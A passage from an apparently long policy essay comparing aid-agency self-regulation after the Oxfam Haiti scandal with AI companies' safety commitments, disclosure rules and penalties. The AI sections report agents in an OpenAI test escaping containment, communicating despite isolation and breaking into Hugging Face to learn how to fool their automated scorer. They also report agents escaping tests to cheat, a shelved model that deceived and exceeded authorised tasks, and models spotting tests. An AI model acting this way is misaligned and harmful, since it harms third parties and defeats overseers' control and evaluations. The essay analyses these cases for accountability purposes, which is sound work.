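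The scheme responds to such worries by saying there is little evidence of stunted careers and plenty of evidence of abusers being rehired. It reported no complaints or lawsuits from 2019 to 2021. For 2022 and 2023 it reported no "upheld" complaints or lawsuits, so some people may have complained without success. Rejected candidates may also decide that a public fight over a sexual misconduct finding would hurt them more than losing the job.

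Some employers have worried that a person they name will sue them. According to Reddick, lawyers advised some agencies that disclosure was risky unless a legal process had led to discipline or dismissal. SCHR accepted that it could not remove this risk but argued that silence was riskier for potential victims. In *100 organisations now part of the Inter-agency Misconduct Disclosure Scheme* (2021), Książek, then the scheme's coordinator, pointed out that its checks closely resemble the references employers already exchange.

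The scheme works best for international employees moving between large agencies, the kind of case that prompted it. A driver or food distributor hired locally in an emergency may have worked only for a shop or a relative, who keeps no personnel file and has no duty to answer a recruiter's questions. For such hires, the scheme advises recruiters to use conditional contracts and close supervision. It encourages checks on volunteers and consultants but does not require them. Checks are therefore optional for the kind of post in which Oxfam rehired one of the men it had dismissed, and for many of the people accused in the Harmonised Reporting Scheme's cases.

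### When aid agencies reviewed each other

SCHR's members had already tried a more demanding kind of peer accountability. Between 2003 and 2006 they reviewed each other's work on preventing sexual exploitation and abuse. In 2007 they began a second round, which looked at how nine organisations, including Oxfam and the UN refugee agency, treated people affected by disasters. They borrowed the method from the OECD, whose member governments have reviewed each other since 1960.

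In the second round, each organisation first assessed itself, at headquarters and in selected countries. A team from several agencies, with an outside facilitator, then read the organisation's documents and spoke to staff, partners and people in affected communities. The team recommended improvements, and the organisation wrote an action plan for yearly review. SCHR (2010) said the exercise was for learning rather than evaluation, so the reviewers used each organisation's own definition of accountability if it had one. Some staff thought this weakened the process.

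The reviewers found that staff of organisations committed to the 1994 Code of Conduct often did not know it, or confused it with their employer's internal code. The report also warned that organisations undermine their promises to affected people when they tolerate managers' abuse of power or lack a trusted way to raise grievances. SCHR published the report in January 2010, the month of the Haiti earthquake, and Oxfam had taken part in the review.

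Agencies could once also use peer review to check whether they met the Core Humanitarian Standard. According to the human rights group IJDH, officials from HQAI and the CHS acknowledged that their less rigorous options might produce less trustworthy assessments. Reviewers from similar agencies understand the work, but they may be lenient with an organisation whose staff will soon review theirs.

Even so, some people interviewed for the 2023 review of CHS verification wanted agencies to review each other as a cheaper alternative to full audits. Peer review still requires money for travel and staff time. CHS Alliance launched a programme to build a network of peer assessors at the end of 2024, but US funding cuts stopped it within months. Members in the same country began forming groups in late 2025 to learn from each other, and the Alliance is still looking for money for collective assessments.

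### What AI companies tell each other

The nearest AI equivalent of a dismissed aid worker is a user whom one company bans for planning a cyberattack, for example, and who then opens an account with a competitor. Users can also take a method of getting round one model's safeguards and try it on another company's model. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that cause concern.

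Confidentiality makes members more willing to share, since a company that admits a weakness does not want attackers or customers to read about it. But the Forum does not appear to publish yearly totals like those of the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme, so outsiders cannot tell how often members exchange warnings. Publishing the number of warnings sent, answered and acted on would reveal no secrets and would show whether members use the agreement.

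OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company therefore published criticism of a competitor that had cooperated in the testing, which the aid agencies did not do in their joint overview of lessons.

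The exercise resembled the SCHR reviews in letting each side use its own measures. It was narrower, because the testers examined models and not the organisations behind them. A company could do well in such a test and still have poor security or ignore its staff's warnings. Nothing obliged either company to repeat the exercise. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said access for safety testing would continue. A commitment to cross-testing should protect that access during commercial disputes.

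### Deadlines for telling the authorities

The Paris Call's promise of shared alerts about serious incidents has no deadline. By contrast, California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

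The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A near miss may not qualify, even if it would give competitors a useful warning.

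These reports go to the authorities, and neither law requires a company to warn its competitors. From 2027 the California office must publish an anonymised yearly summary, which will help researchers but come too late for a company running a similar test the week after an incident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

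| Date in 2026 | What happened or became public |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents organise and carry out the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
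| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff present further details at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out within days, while the company was still working out whether the intruders had reached customers' data. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the intrusion. OpenAI did not know either, and wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer.

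An organisation is more likely to report an incident frankly when a peer can check its account. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after it had the evidence, which was better than Oxfam's 2011 report to its regulator, which left out the most serious facts. But Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and was already investigating, so OpenAI would have risked exposure by staying silent. Nobody outside Oxfam had comparable evidence about Haiti.

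The reporting laws would have made little difference to the timing. If the reporting periods had started on 20 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August, long after the agents had finished. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, and the company conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. When a reporting period starts at discovery, a company that detects an incident later also has until later to report it.

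AI companies could copy the design of the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme, in which every member must answer a standard question. When an organisation reports an attack by unidentified AI agents, each developer would have, say, 48 hours to search its own systems and reply that its models were involved, that they were not, or that it cannot tell. On 17 July OpenAI might truthfully have replied that it could not tell. Hugging Face would at least have known where to keep asking, and the search might have uncovered the evidence sooner.

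### What the outside investigation added

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. As usual, METR took no payment.

The most useful contribution of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was a better explanation of the agents' motive. It concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to their test and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said the agents broke in to steal the answers. A company that believed this might have responded by guarding its answer keys more closely, which would not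 have removed the motive.

The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Other developers can use these findings to check their own tests for impossible tasks and unexpected communication, without needing to know how the agents got in.

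OpenAI set limits on the work. The investigation focused on one week and left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important that they were not allowed to describe. They said it had not, except where marked in the text. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents, which another company would want to see before running a similar test.

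A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called these terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, required by law if companies would not grant them. The investigators thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable. The terms were generous for an investigation that nobody could have compelled, but they let OpenAI set the scope when it had a great deal to lose. California has since sued the company over the attack.

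Anthropic has reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

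The companies could agree on the terms before the next incident. They could name a panel of investigators, guarantee a minimum level of access, and allow redactions only for personal data and details that would help an attacker. They would also have to let the investigators decide which period to examine. These terms should be easier to negotiate now, while no company knows who will need the investigators next.

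## Attaching consequences and holding firm under pressure

An outside investigation can show that an organisation broke a promise, but the organisation loses little unless somebody acts on the findings. In the aid sector, donors can withhold grants, the public can cancel monthly gifts, regulators can use legal powers, and the sector's own bodies can suspend or expel a member. Oxfam faced the first three after The Times published the Haiti story in February 2018.

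### What Oxfam lost after 2018

The British government gave Oxfam no new funding for most of the next five years. Oxfam agreed in February 2018 to stop bidding for UK aid. It could bid again briefly in 2021, until safeguarding allegations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo led to a second pause. That pause ended on 10 November 2022, according to the UK government's *UK aid funding open to Oxfam* (2022).

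Other donors returned sooner. Sweden's aid agency resumed funding in March 2018, and the European Commission lifted its suspension later that year, Devex reported. Institutional donors had supplied just under half of Oxfam's £409 million income in 2016–17, so a longer boycott by all of them could have crippled the charity. Haiti went further than any donor by banning Oxfam GB from working there, according to The Week's *How has Oxfam sex scandal affected the charity?*

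Many members of the public left too, with 7,000 regular givers cancelling their direct debits within weeks, according to Civil Society's *Legacy boost sees Oxfam income increase despite ‘our most difficult year’*. Oxfam's fundraisers assumed in March that everyone who was going to react had already done so. But by July the charity had lost as many regular givers since the story broke as it normally loses in a year, they admitted in Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018). Devex put the total loss at one in ten regular givers.

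Some of the damage fell on people who had nothing to do with Haiti. The South China Morning Post's *Oxfam Hong Kong loses 715 donors worth over HK$1.1 million a year* reported the loss at a separate affiliate, although the 715 were under 1% of its monthly donors.

Oxfam's total income did not fall immediately after the scandal. Civil Society reported that it reached a record £427 million in the year to March 2018, even though donations and legacies fell by £15 million. According to Devex, it rose to £434 million the following year, when Oxfam received exceptionally large legacies, and then dropped to £376 million.

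Regular giving is a better measure of public trust, because supporters can stop at any time. It fell by 10%, from £52.2 million in 2018 to £47 million in 2019, and had fallen further to £41.9 million by 2022–23, according to UK Fundraising. The scandal may explain much less of the later fall than of the first, since the pandemic and rising household bills came in between. When Oxfam reported a deficit for 2024–25 and confirmed more than 140 job cuts, its chief executive cited deep cuts in aid funding, according to Civil Society's *Oxfam reports financial deficit as over 140 staff cuts confirmed*.

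After its losses in 2018, Oxfam cut £16 million from its costs, partly from programme budgets. Aid recipients therefore bore some of the punishment for abuse that other aid recipients, or their neighbours, had suffered. Donors know this, so a threat to withhold funding from a large agency for a long time is hard to believe.

The timing also weakened the deterrent. The losses came seven years after Oxfam's incomplete report to the regulator, once a newspaper had printed what the report left out. Suppose an agency's managers know that a full report will cost them £5 million in grants, while a vague one will cost £30 million if the truth comes out. If they put the chance of that at one in ten, their expected loss from a vague report is only £3 million. Donors can change this calculation by treating agencies that report promptly far more leniently than those that wait for the press to expose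 them.

### Donors that reward an audit

Some donors now offer a reward as well as a threat by accepting an audit against the Core Humanitarian Standard in place of some of their own checks before awarding a grant. Aid workers call this passporting. At the end of 2025, CHS Alliance counted 12 donors that required or formally requested use of the standard, and 15 more donors and other bodies that recognised it without requiring it.

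By June 2026 the first group had grown to 13, according to CHS Alliance's *External Endorsement & Recognition of CHS and CHS Verification* (2026), but their terms differ a good deal.

| What the donor does | Donors |
|---|---|
| Funds only agencies that have passed through an outside audit | Danish foreign ministry (strategic partnerships), Luxembourg, Dutch Relief Alliance, Britain's Disasters Emergency Committee |
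| Asks for a certificate or equivalent proof of competence | Radiohjälpen (Sweden) |
| Asks for any form of verification, including a self-assessment in progress | Ireland |
| Shortens or replaces some of its own checks | Britain, Germany, European Commission, Swiss Solidarity, Danish Emergency Relief Fund |
| Pays up to 80% of the cost of certification | Sweden |
| Plans a pilot | UN humanitarian office (OCHA) |

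Only four of the 13 make an outside audit a firm condition of funding, and the United States, for decades the largest humanitarian donor, is not among them.

Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), which replaced DFID in 2020, still checks certified agencies itself, but agencies can use their audit reports to meet "large parts" of its requirements (FCDO, 2025). OCHA's pilot could matter more, because OCHA manages pooled funds that many governments contribute to. A joint exercise by OCHA, HQAI and CHS Alliance found that fund managers could use CHS audits to answer 90% of their questions at least in part.

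In terms of club theory, passporting raises the reward for joining without making it harder or more expensive to join. It also makes HQAI's sanctions more severe, because an agency that loses its certificate can no longer get money from Luxembourg and has to go back to the longer application in London.

However, passporting spreads mistakes. If HQAI's auditors miss a broken complaints system, every donor that relies on them misses it too, so the FCDO has good reason to keep some of its own checks. Germany also accepts self-assessments, and agencies tend to score themselves generously.

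### The regulator's limits and the case for an ombudsman

A regulator can compel an organisation to hand over documents, a power donors usually lack. But the Charity Commission told MPs in 2018 that it had fewer than 300 permanent staff for 168,000 registered charities. About 17,000 of those charities said they worked abroad. Staff also dealt with 100,000 contact requests a year. The government had agreed to give the Commission an extra £5 million a year, but that was before the Haiti story led to a surge in safeguarding reports.

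Jurisdiction would have remained a problem even with more staff. Helen Evans, Oxfam's former head of safeguarding, told the MPs that in a typical case the abuse happens in one country, the victim comes from a second, and the perpetrator comes from a third and then moves to a fourth. She wanted a dedicated regulator for aid. The Commission preferred to copy the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments agree standards against money laundering, review each other and name countries that do not cooperate.

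In July 2018 the International Development Committee concluded that "self-regulation has failed", mainly because victims had nowhere else to turn when an organisation failed to hold an abuser to account. The MPs proposed an independent aid ombudsman, who would hear appeals but not run or license agencies. If an agency dismissed a woman's complaint or never answered it, she or somebody acting for her could ask the ombudsman to review it. Asmita Naik, co-author of the West Africa report, told the committee that people inside an organisation needed the same recourse when its leaders resisted.

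Caroline Nursey, who chaired Bond, the network of British development charities, objected that more external regulation of any kind might become a "tick-box" exercise, and said agencies needed to change their culture from within. She also doubted that aid recipients would be able to find an ombudsman. The minister responsible for DFID added that other donor governments feared duplicating existing bodies. The MPs replied that an ombudsman would not be a "global Charity Commission", but accepted that reaching victims would be difficult and expensive.

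Nursey's point about reach is the hardest to answer, since most aid recipients do not know how to complain even to the agency helping them. It is a weaker objection to an appeals body than to a general complaints line, because an agency could give every complainant the ombudsman's details along with its decision. But this would not help people who never complain. In Haiti, the allegations that led to action came from Oxfam's senior staff, so an ombudsman closed to staff would probably have had no case to hear.

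The government replied that it "partially" agreed (International Development Committee, 2018). The Netherlands had arranged an independent study of the idea and circulated it on 17 October 2018, one day before an international safeguarding summit in London. DFID told the MPs that this was too late to agree on next steps at the summit, and that donors would examine the study over the coming months. There still appears to be no such ombudsman, nearly 30 years after agencies first explored the idea.

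DFID answered three of the MPs' other recommendations by saying that each group of organisations had brought its own commitments to the summit, so it was "not in DFID's gift" to secure a commitment from all of them. DFID could not bind the whole sector, but it could set terms for the agencies it funded, and sometimes did. Its new due diligence rules barred funding for any organisation without a whistleblowing policy.

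### The sector's own sanctions

The sector's own bodies can suspend, expel or delist a member. These sanctions embarrass an agency but rarely cost it money directly, and they cannot be applied to agencies that never joined.

The CHS Alliance's 2026 accountability report draws on data from more than 200 verified organisations. It concluded that standards, mechanisms and reporting requirements had multiplied but had not consistently changed behaviour or "produced consequences when commitments are ignored". In March 2026 the CHS Alliance also reported that 26% of perpetrators of sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment face no consequences.

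An organisation that promotes a voluntary standard has little reason to exaggerate the failure of such standards, but it does have reason to want stronger backing from donors, and the report recommends making commitments enforceable. Even so, the report's conclusion matches Oxfam's experience, as Oxfam's heaviest losses came from outside the sector's own schemes.

### How the aid cuts of 2025 affected safeguarding

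Early in 2025 the US government cancelled much of its foreign aid, and other donors also made cuts. In OCHA's *US funding freeze global survey, round 2*, 68% of organisations that had received American money reported losing at least one award. Agencies then had to decide which commitments they could still afford.

Surveys that asked about safeguarding include one by the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, one by CHS Alliance and Sphere (described in Wood's *Cut to the Core*, 2025), and Bond's *How are reduced aid budgets impacting our abilities to keep people safe?* (2025).

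| Survey in 2025 | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-Agency Standing Committee, March and April | Aid organisations | 29% had reduced or suspended work against sexual exploitation |
| OCHA, March | 981 responses across 68 operations | 17% had reduced safeguarding measures |
| CHS Alliance and Sphere, by May | 55 organisations | 49% had lost safeguarding capacity |
| Bond | British NGOs | Cuts had affected the safeguarding budgets of 45%, against 20% in 2024 |

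The figures differ partly because the survey questions differed. An agency that has lost one trainer, for example, has lost capacity but may not have suspended any work. Organisations also chose whether to answer, and OCHA warned that its results should be read with caution for that reason. The surveys are good evidence that many agencies cut safeguarding, but they don't reliably show how many. The 29% figure is a reasonable middle estimate for the first months.

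Agencies kept their safeguarding commitments on paper while losing the staff who were supposed to carry them out. One respondent told Wood's organisation that it had let its safeguarding staff go because "these roles are no longer considered essential". In Bond's survey, 40% of organisations had less than one full-time safeguarding post, yet 85% said they had made progress on safeguarding in the past year. Much of that progress consisted of new policies, written procedures and better internal coordination, which cost less than staff. Nobody in these surveys proposed dropping the standards.

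Safeguarding was easy to cut because many agencies had never budgeted for it properly. Wilton Park's *Preserving organisational resourcing* (2025), from a conference on the cuts, notes that many had no extra money for this work or did not know how much they spent on it. Without a separate budget line, outsiders cannot easily see when safeguarding is cut. A commitment could prevent this by setting a minimum number of posts or share of spending and requiring the organisation to report the figure every year.

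The British government had led much of the reform since 2018, but it then added to the pressure. It is cutting aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027–28, and in March 2026 it announced that safeguarding would be cut disproportionately, according to Bond's *Have the 2026 ODA allocations highlighted a decline in keeping communities safe?* (2026). Bond complained that nobody knew whether the FCDO would stop paying for safeguarding within grants or cut the projects that serve the whole sector. Six weeks later, FCDO (2026) reported telling international bodies that protection from abuse was required "regardless of budgetary pressures". The FCDO still supports some of this work, having put money into a new shared fund managed by CHS Alliance. But the budget will probably influence an agency's decisions about what to cut more than the FCDO's message will.

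### How AI companies rewrote their safety frameworks

AI companies have plenty of money but are afraid of falling behind. The three that published the first frontier safety frameworks have all since made some of their promises depend on what their competitors do.

Google DeepMind revised its framework first, in February 2025. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, arguing that they would protect society only if every relevant company applied them. It warned that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. That September, it widened the framework to cover models that manipulate people or interfere with attempts to shut them down.

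In August 2025, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and had earlier described the release as experimental. As with Oxfam and the word "beneficiary", the dispute depended on a term the commitments had left undefined, in this case "release".

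OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and moved it to other policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose.

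Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved protection against theft by state-level attackers into the second group.

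Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but did not prove it was high.
- The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at federal level.
- One company could not meet some of the later requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

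Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider "heightened competition" was also a factor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the underlying argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen".

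In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the fullest outside analysis, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was never unconditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

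Williams and Freund worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and it added commitments to publish reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. The goals are not binding, and the reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could also have promised minimum staffing or investment for its goals, a remedy much like the one for the loss of safeguarding posts at aid agencies.

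They ended up mildly favourable, because they preferred an honest text to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. Others were much harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless.

Both reactions are partly right. The promise of a pause that nobody expected to happen gave the public false reassurance, and Anthropic's openness lets outsiders see exactly what it withdrew. But the company changed the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind competitors. Had it waited, it would have had to pause or explain publicly why it was going ahead with a particular model. When a promise gets harder to keep over time, forecasters should therefore expect the company to revise it before it becomes hardest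 to keep. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

### When companies accepted a cost

Companies have also kept promises that slowed them down. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards once a model might help someone with modest resources make a chemical or biological weapon. The company activated these safeguards in May 2025, although it was not sure its models had crossed the threshold. It considered the burden reasonable and says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous requests.

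OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the company gave up a release planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

The sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The decision was also largely in OpenAI's commercial interest, since a model that ignores its instructions is a poor product and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months before. The case shows that an AI company will delay a model for weeks because of its own tests, but it is weak evidence of whether one would stop for a year while a rival moved ahead with a model that customers wanted.

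### What a breach could cost an AI company

Three laws already put a price on some breaches, or soon will.

| Law | Largest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission powers since August 2026 |

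SB 53 comes closest to making voluntary promises enforceable. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer does not follow its own published framework. The developer can still weaken the framework without penalty, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so the penalty may not cover promises that appear only in its voluntary policy.

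The American fines are small for companies of this size. New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose $500 million by delaying a model to meet a safety duty. A $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. A European fine could reach $600 million, but on money alone the company would delay only if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was above 83%. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, which a rich company cannot treat as a business expense.

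The Commission may soon test these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the largest fines would not apply even to incidents this serious.

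California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A court could rule on conduct that no published framework mentions, and could order OpenAI to hand over records that it kept out of the voluntary investigation. But the case may take years, and a company that expects a lawsuit may volunteer less information. The state could reduce that risk, as aid donors could, by giving clear credit for prompt disclosure.

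Members of Congress have proposed three main bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Requiring approval before release would change companies' incentives most, because a developer could not earn money from a model first and contest a fine later.

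Insurers could charge careless AI companies more than careful ones, but so far parts of the industry have preferred to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion removes cover from careful and careless businesses alike, so it gives them no reason to improve. Insurers would need comparable safety data before they could set different prices, and public audit summaries could supply some of it.

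Customers can press a company to keep its commitments or to drop them. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation. Whatever the final ruling, Anthropic was penalized for holding to a limit it had set itself.

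A large customer that wanted to reward caution could copy the aid donors. A bank or a health service could shorten its own security review for any AI company whose outside auditor publishes a summary of its findings, and return to the full review if the company lost the auditor's approval. Customers cannot yet rely on the September 2026 accord for this, because it does not require signatories to publish what their auditors find.

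## Whether aid agencies and AI companies are comparable

AI companies are better placed than aid agencies to regulate themselves in some respects and much worse placed in others. A bank that relied on an AI company's audit as some donors rely on an aid agency's would be assuming that voluntary rules work much the same way in both sectors. The chemical industry and American nuclear operators offer a further check, because researchers have measured pollution, accidents and plant performance in those industries, while nobody has reliably measured how much abuse aid workers commit.

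### Seven features of the two sectors

| Feature | Aid agencies | AI companies | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of organisations | 491 endorse the CHS | Six signed the September 2026 accord | AI |
| Who pays | Donors, who do not receive the aid | Customers and investors | AI, slightly |
| Whether affected people can leave | Rarely | Users usually can; third parties cannot | AI, for users |
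| How visible harm is | Victims know, but headquarters often does not | Companies can record and test models, but outsiders see little | Unclear |
| How fast the work changes | Slowly | Several major models a year | Aid |
| Staff bargaining power | Weak, especially for local staff | Strong, unless equity is at risk | AI |
| Rivalry between members | Competition for grants | Competition for customers, investment and a technical lead | Aid |

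AI companies do better than aid agencies on four of the seven features, but the features are not equally important. The small number of companies is a real advantage. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) contrasts perhaps a dozen frontier developers with the more than 3,000 members of FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. An AI company could not hide among a dozen the way the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid among thousands of brokers. But each developer has far more political influence than a typical broker or charity, and if even one does not take part, it leaves a large gap.

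AI companies' advantage over aid agencies in being paid by the people they serve is smaller than it looks. Manufacturers pay the American certifier UL to test their products, and the tests stay honest largely because the buyers are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that this does not work for frontier AI, because much of the risk falls on people who never bought anything. The victim of an AI cyberattack, for example, has no more influence over the developer's income than a refugee has over a donor's grant.

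Fast development and rivalry between companies make each other worse. Suppose a new model leads the market for six months before a competitor overtakes it. A one-month delay for safety tests would lose the company a sixth of that time. A charity that takes an extra month to set up a complaints line loses almost nothing. Thomas adds that a slower company may lose the investors who would pay for its next model.

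### Known offences and unfamiliar failures

The most important difference is the kind of harm each can cause. Sexual exploitation by aid workers breaks known rules and is common enough to count. A severe AI failure, such as a model helping someone release a dangerous virus, may never happen, or may happen once and kill thousands of people. The engineers who trained the model may be unable to explain its behavior.

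AI also causes frequent harm to individuals, including fake sexual images and scams with cloned voices. The aid record applies fairly directly to those cases. It is a much poorer guide to rare disasters, about which complaints, audits and scandals provide less information.

Counting cases can't show whether a commitment worked when there are hardly any cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six companies each have an independent 2% chance of a severe failure each year. The chance that none of them has one in three years is 70%. If a new commitment halved the risk, that chance would rise to 83%, so three years without a severe failure would be very weak evidence that the commitment had worked. Among hundreds of aid cases, a halving would be obvious, provided that people were still reporting the same share of them.

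Nuclear operators have the same problem and deal with it by tracking events that happen more often than meltdowns, such as emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure. AI companies could track escapes from test environments, successful attempts to bypass safeguards, and the hours between an incident and the first alert. These figures would suffer from under-reporting, as complaints do.

Auditing whether an organisation follows its rules helps only if following them prevents the harm. Aid agencies' rules against sexual exploitation mostly do prevent it when followed, because they forbid the harmful act itself. But an AI company could honestly run every test in its safety framework and still release a dangerous model because nobody had thought of the right test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which uses clinical trials and aviation as models for AI, acknowledges that experts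 disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. It also calls audits before release "a moving target", because models' capabilities change quickly.

An auditor can repeat a test on an AI model thousands of times, which nobody can do with an aid worker. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a run of 30,000 test conversations has a 95% chance of revealing it. This assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. But current models often identify conversations as possible tests, and an attacker will search for conditions that the testers missed.

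Aid agencies have also been able to learn from one scandal after another. The abuse in West Africa, Haiti and Congo was terrible for the victims, but the agencies survived each time and could change their rules. Thomas argues that AI regulation cannot wait for this kind of lesson, because the worst harms may be irreversible and too large for anyone to compensate for.

Organisations may also learn too narrowly from a disaster. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the US government and the oil industry improved tanker safety and the response to tanker spills. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout concluded that government and industry had made too little effort to apply the same lessons to deepwater drilling. AI companies could repeat this mistake after the Hugging Face break-in if they strengthen their test environments but not their monitoring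 of agents used elsewhere.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 by requiring every member to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 management practices.

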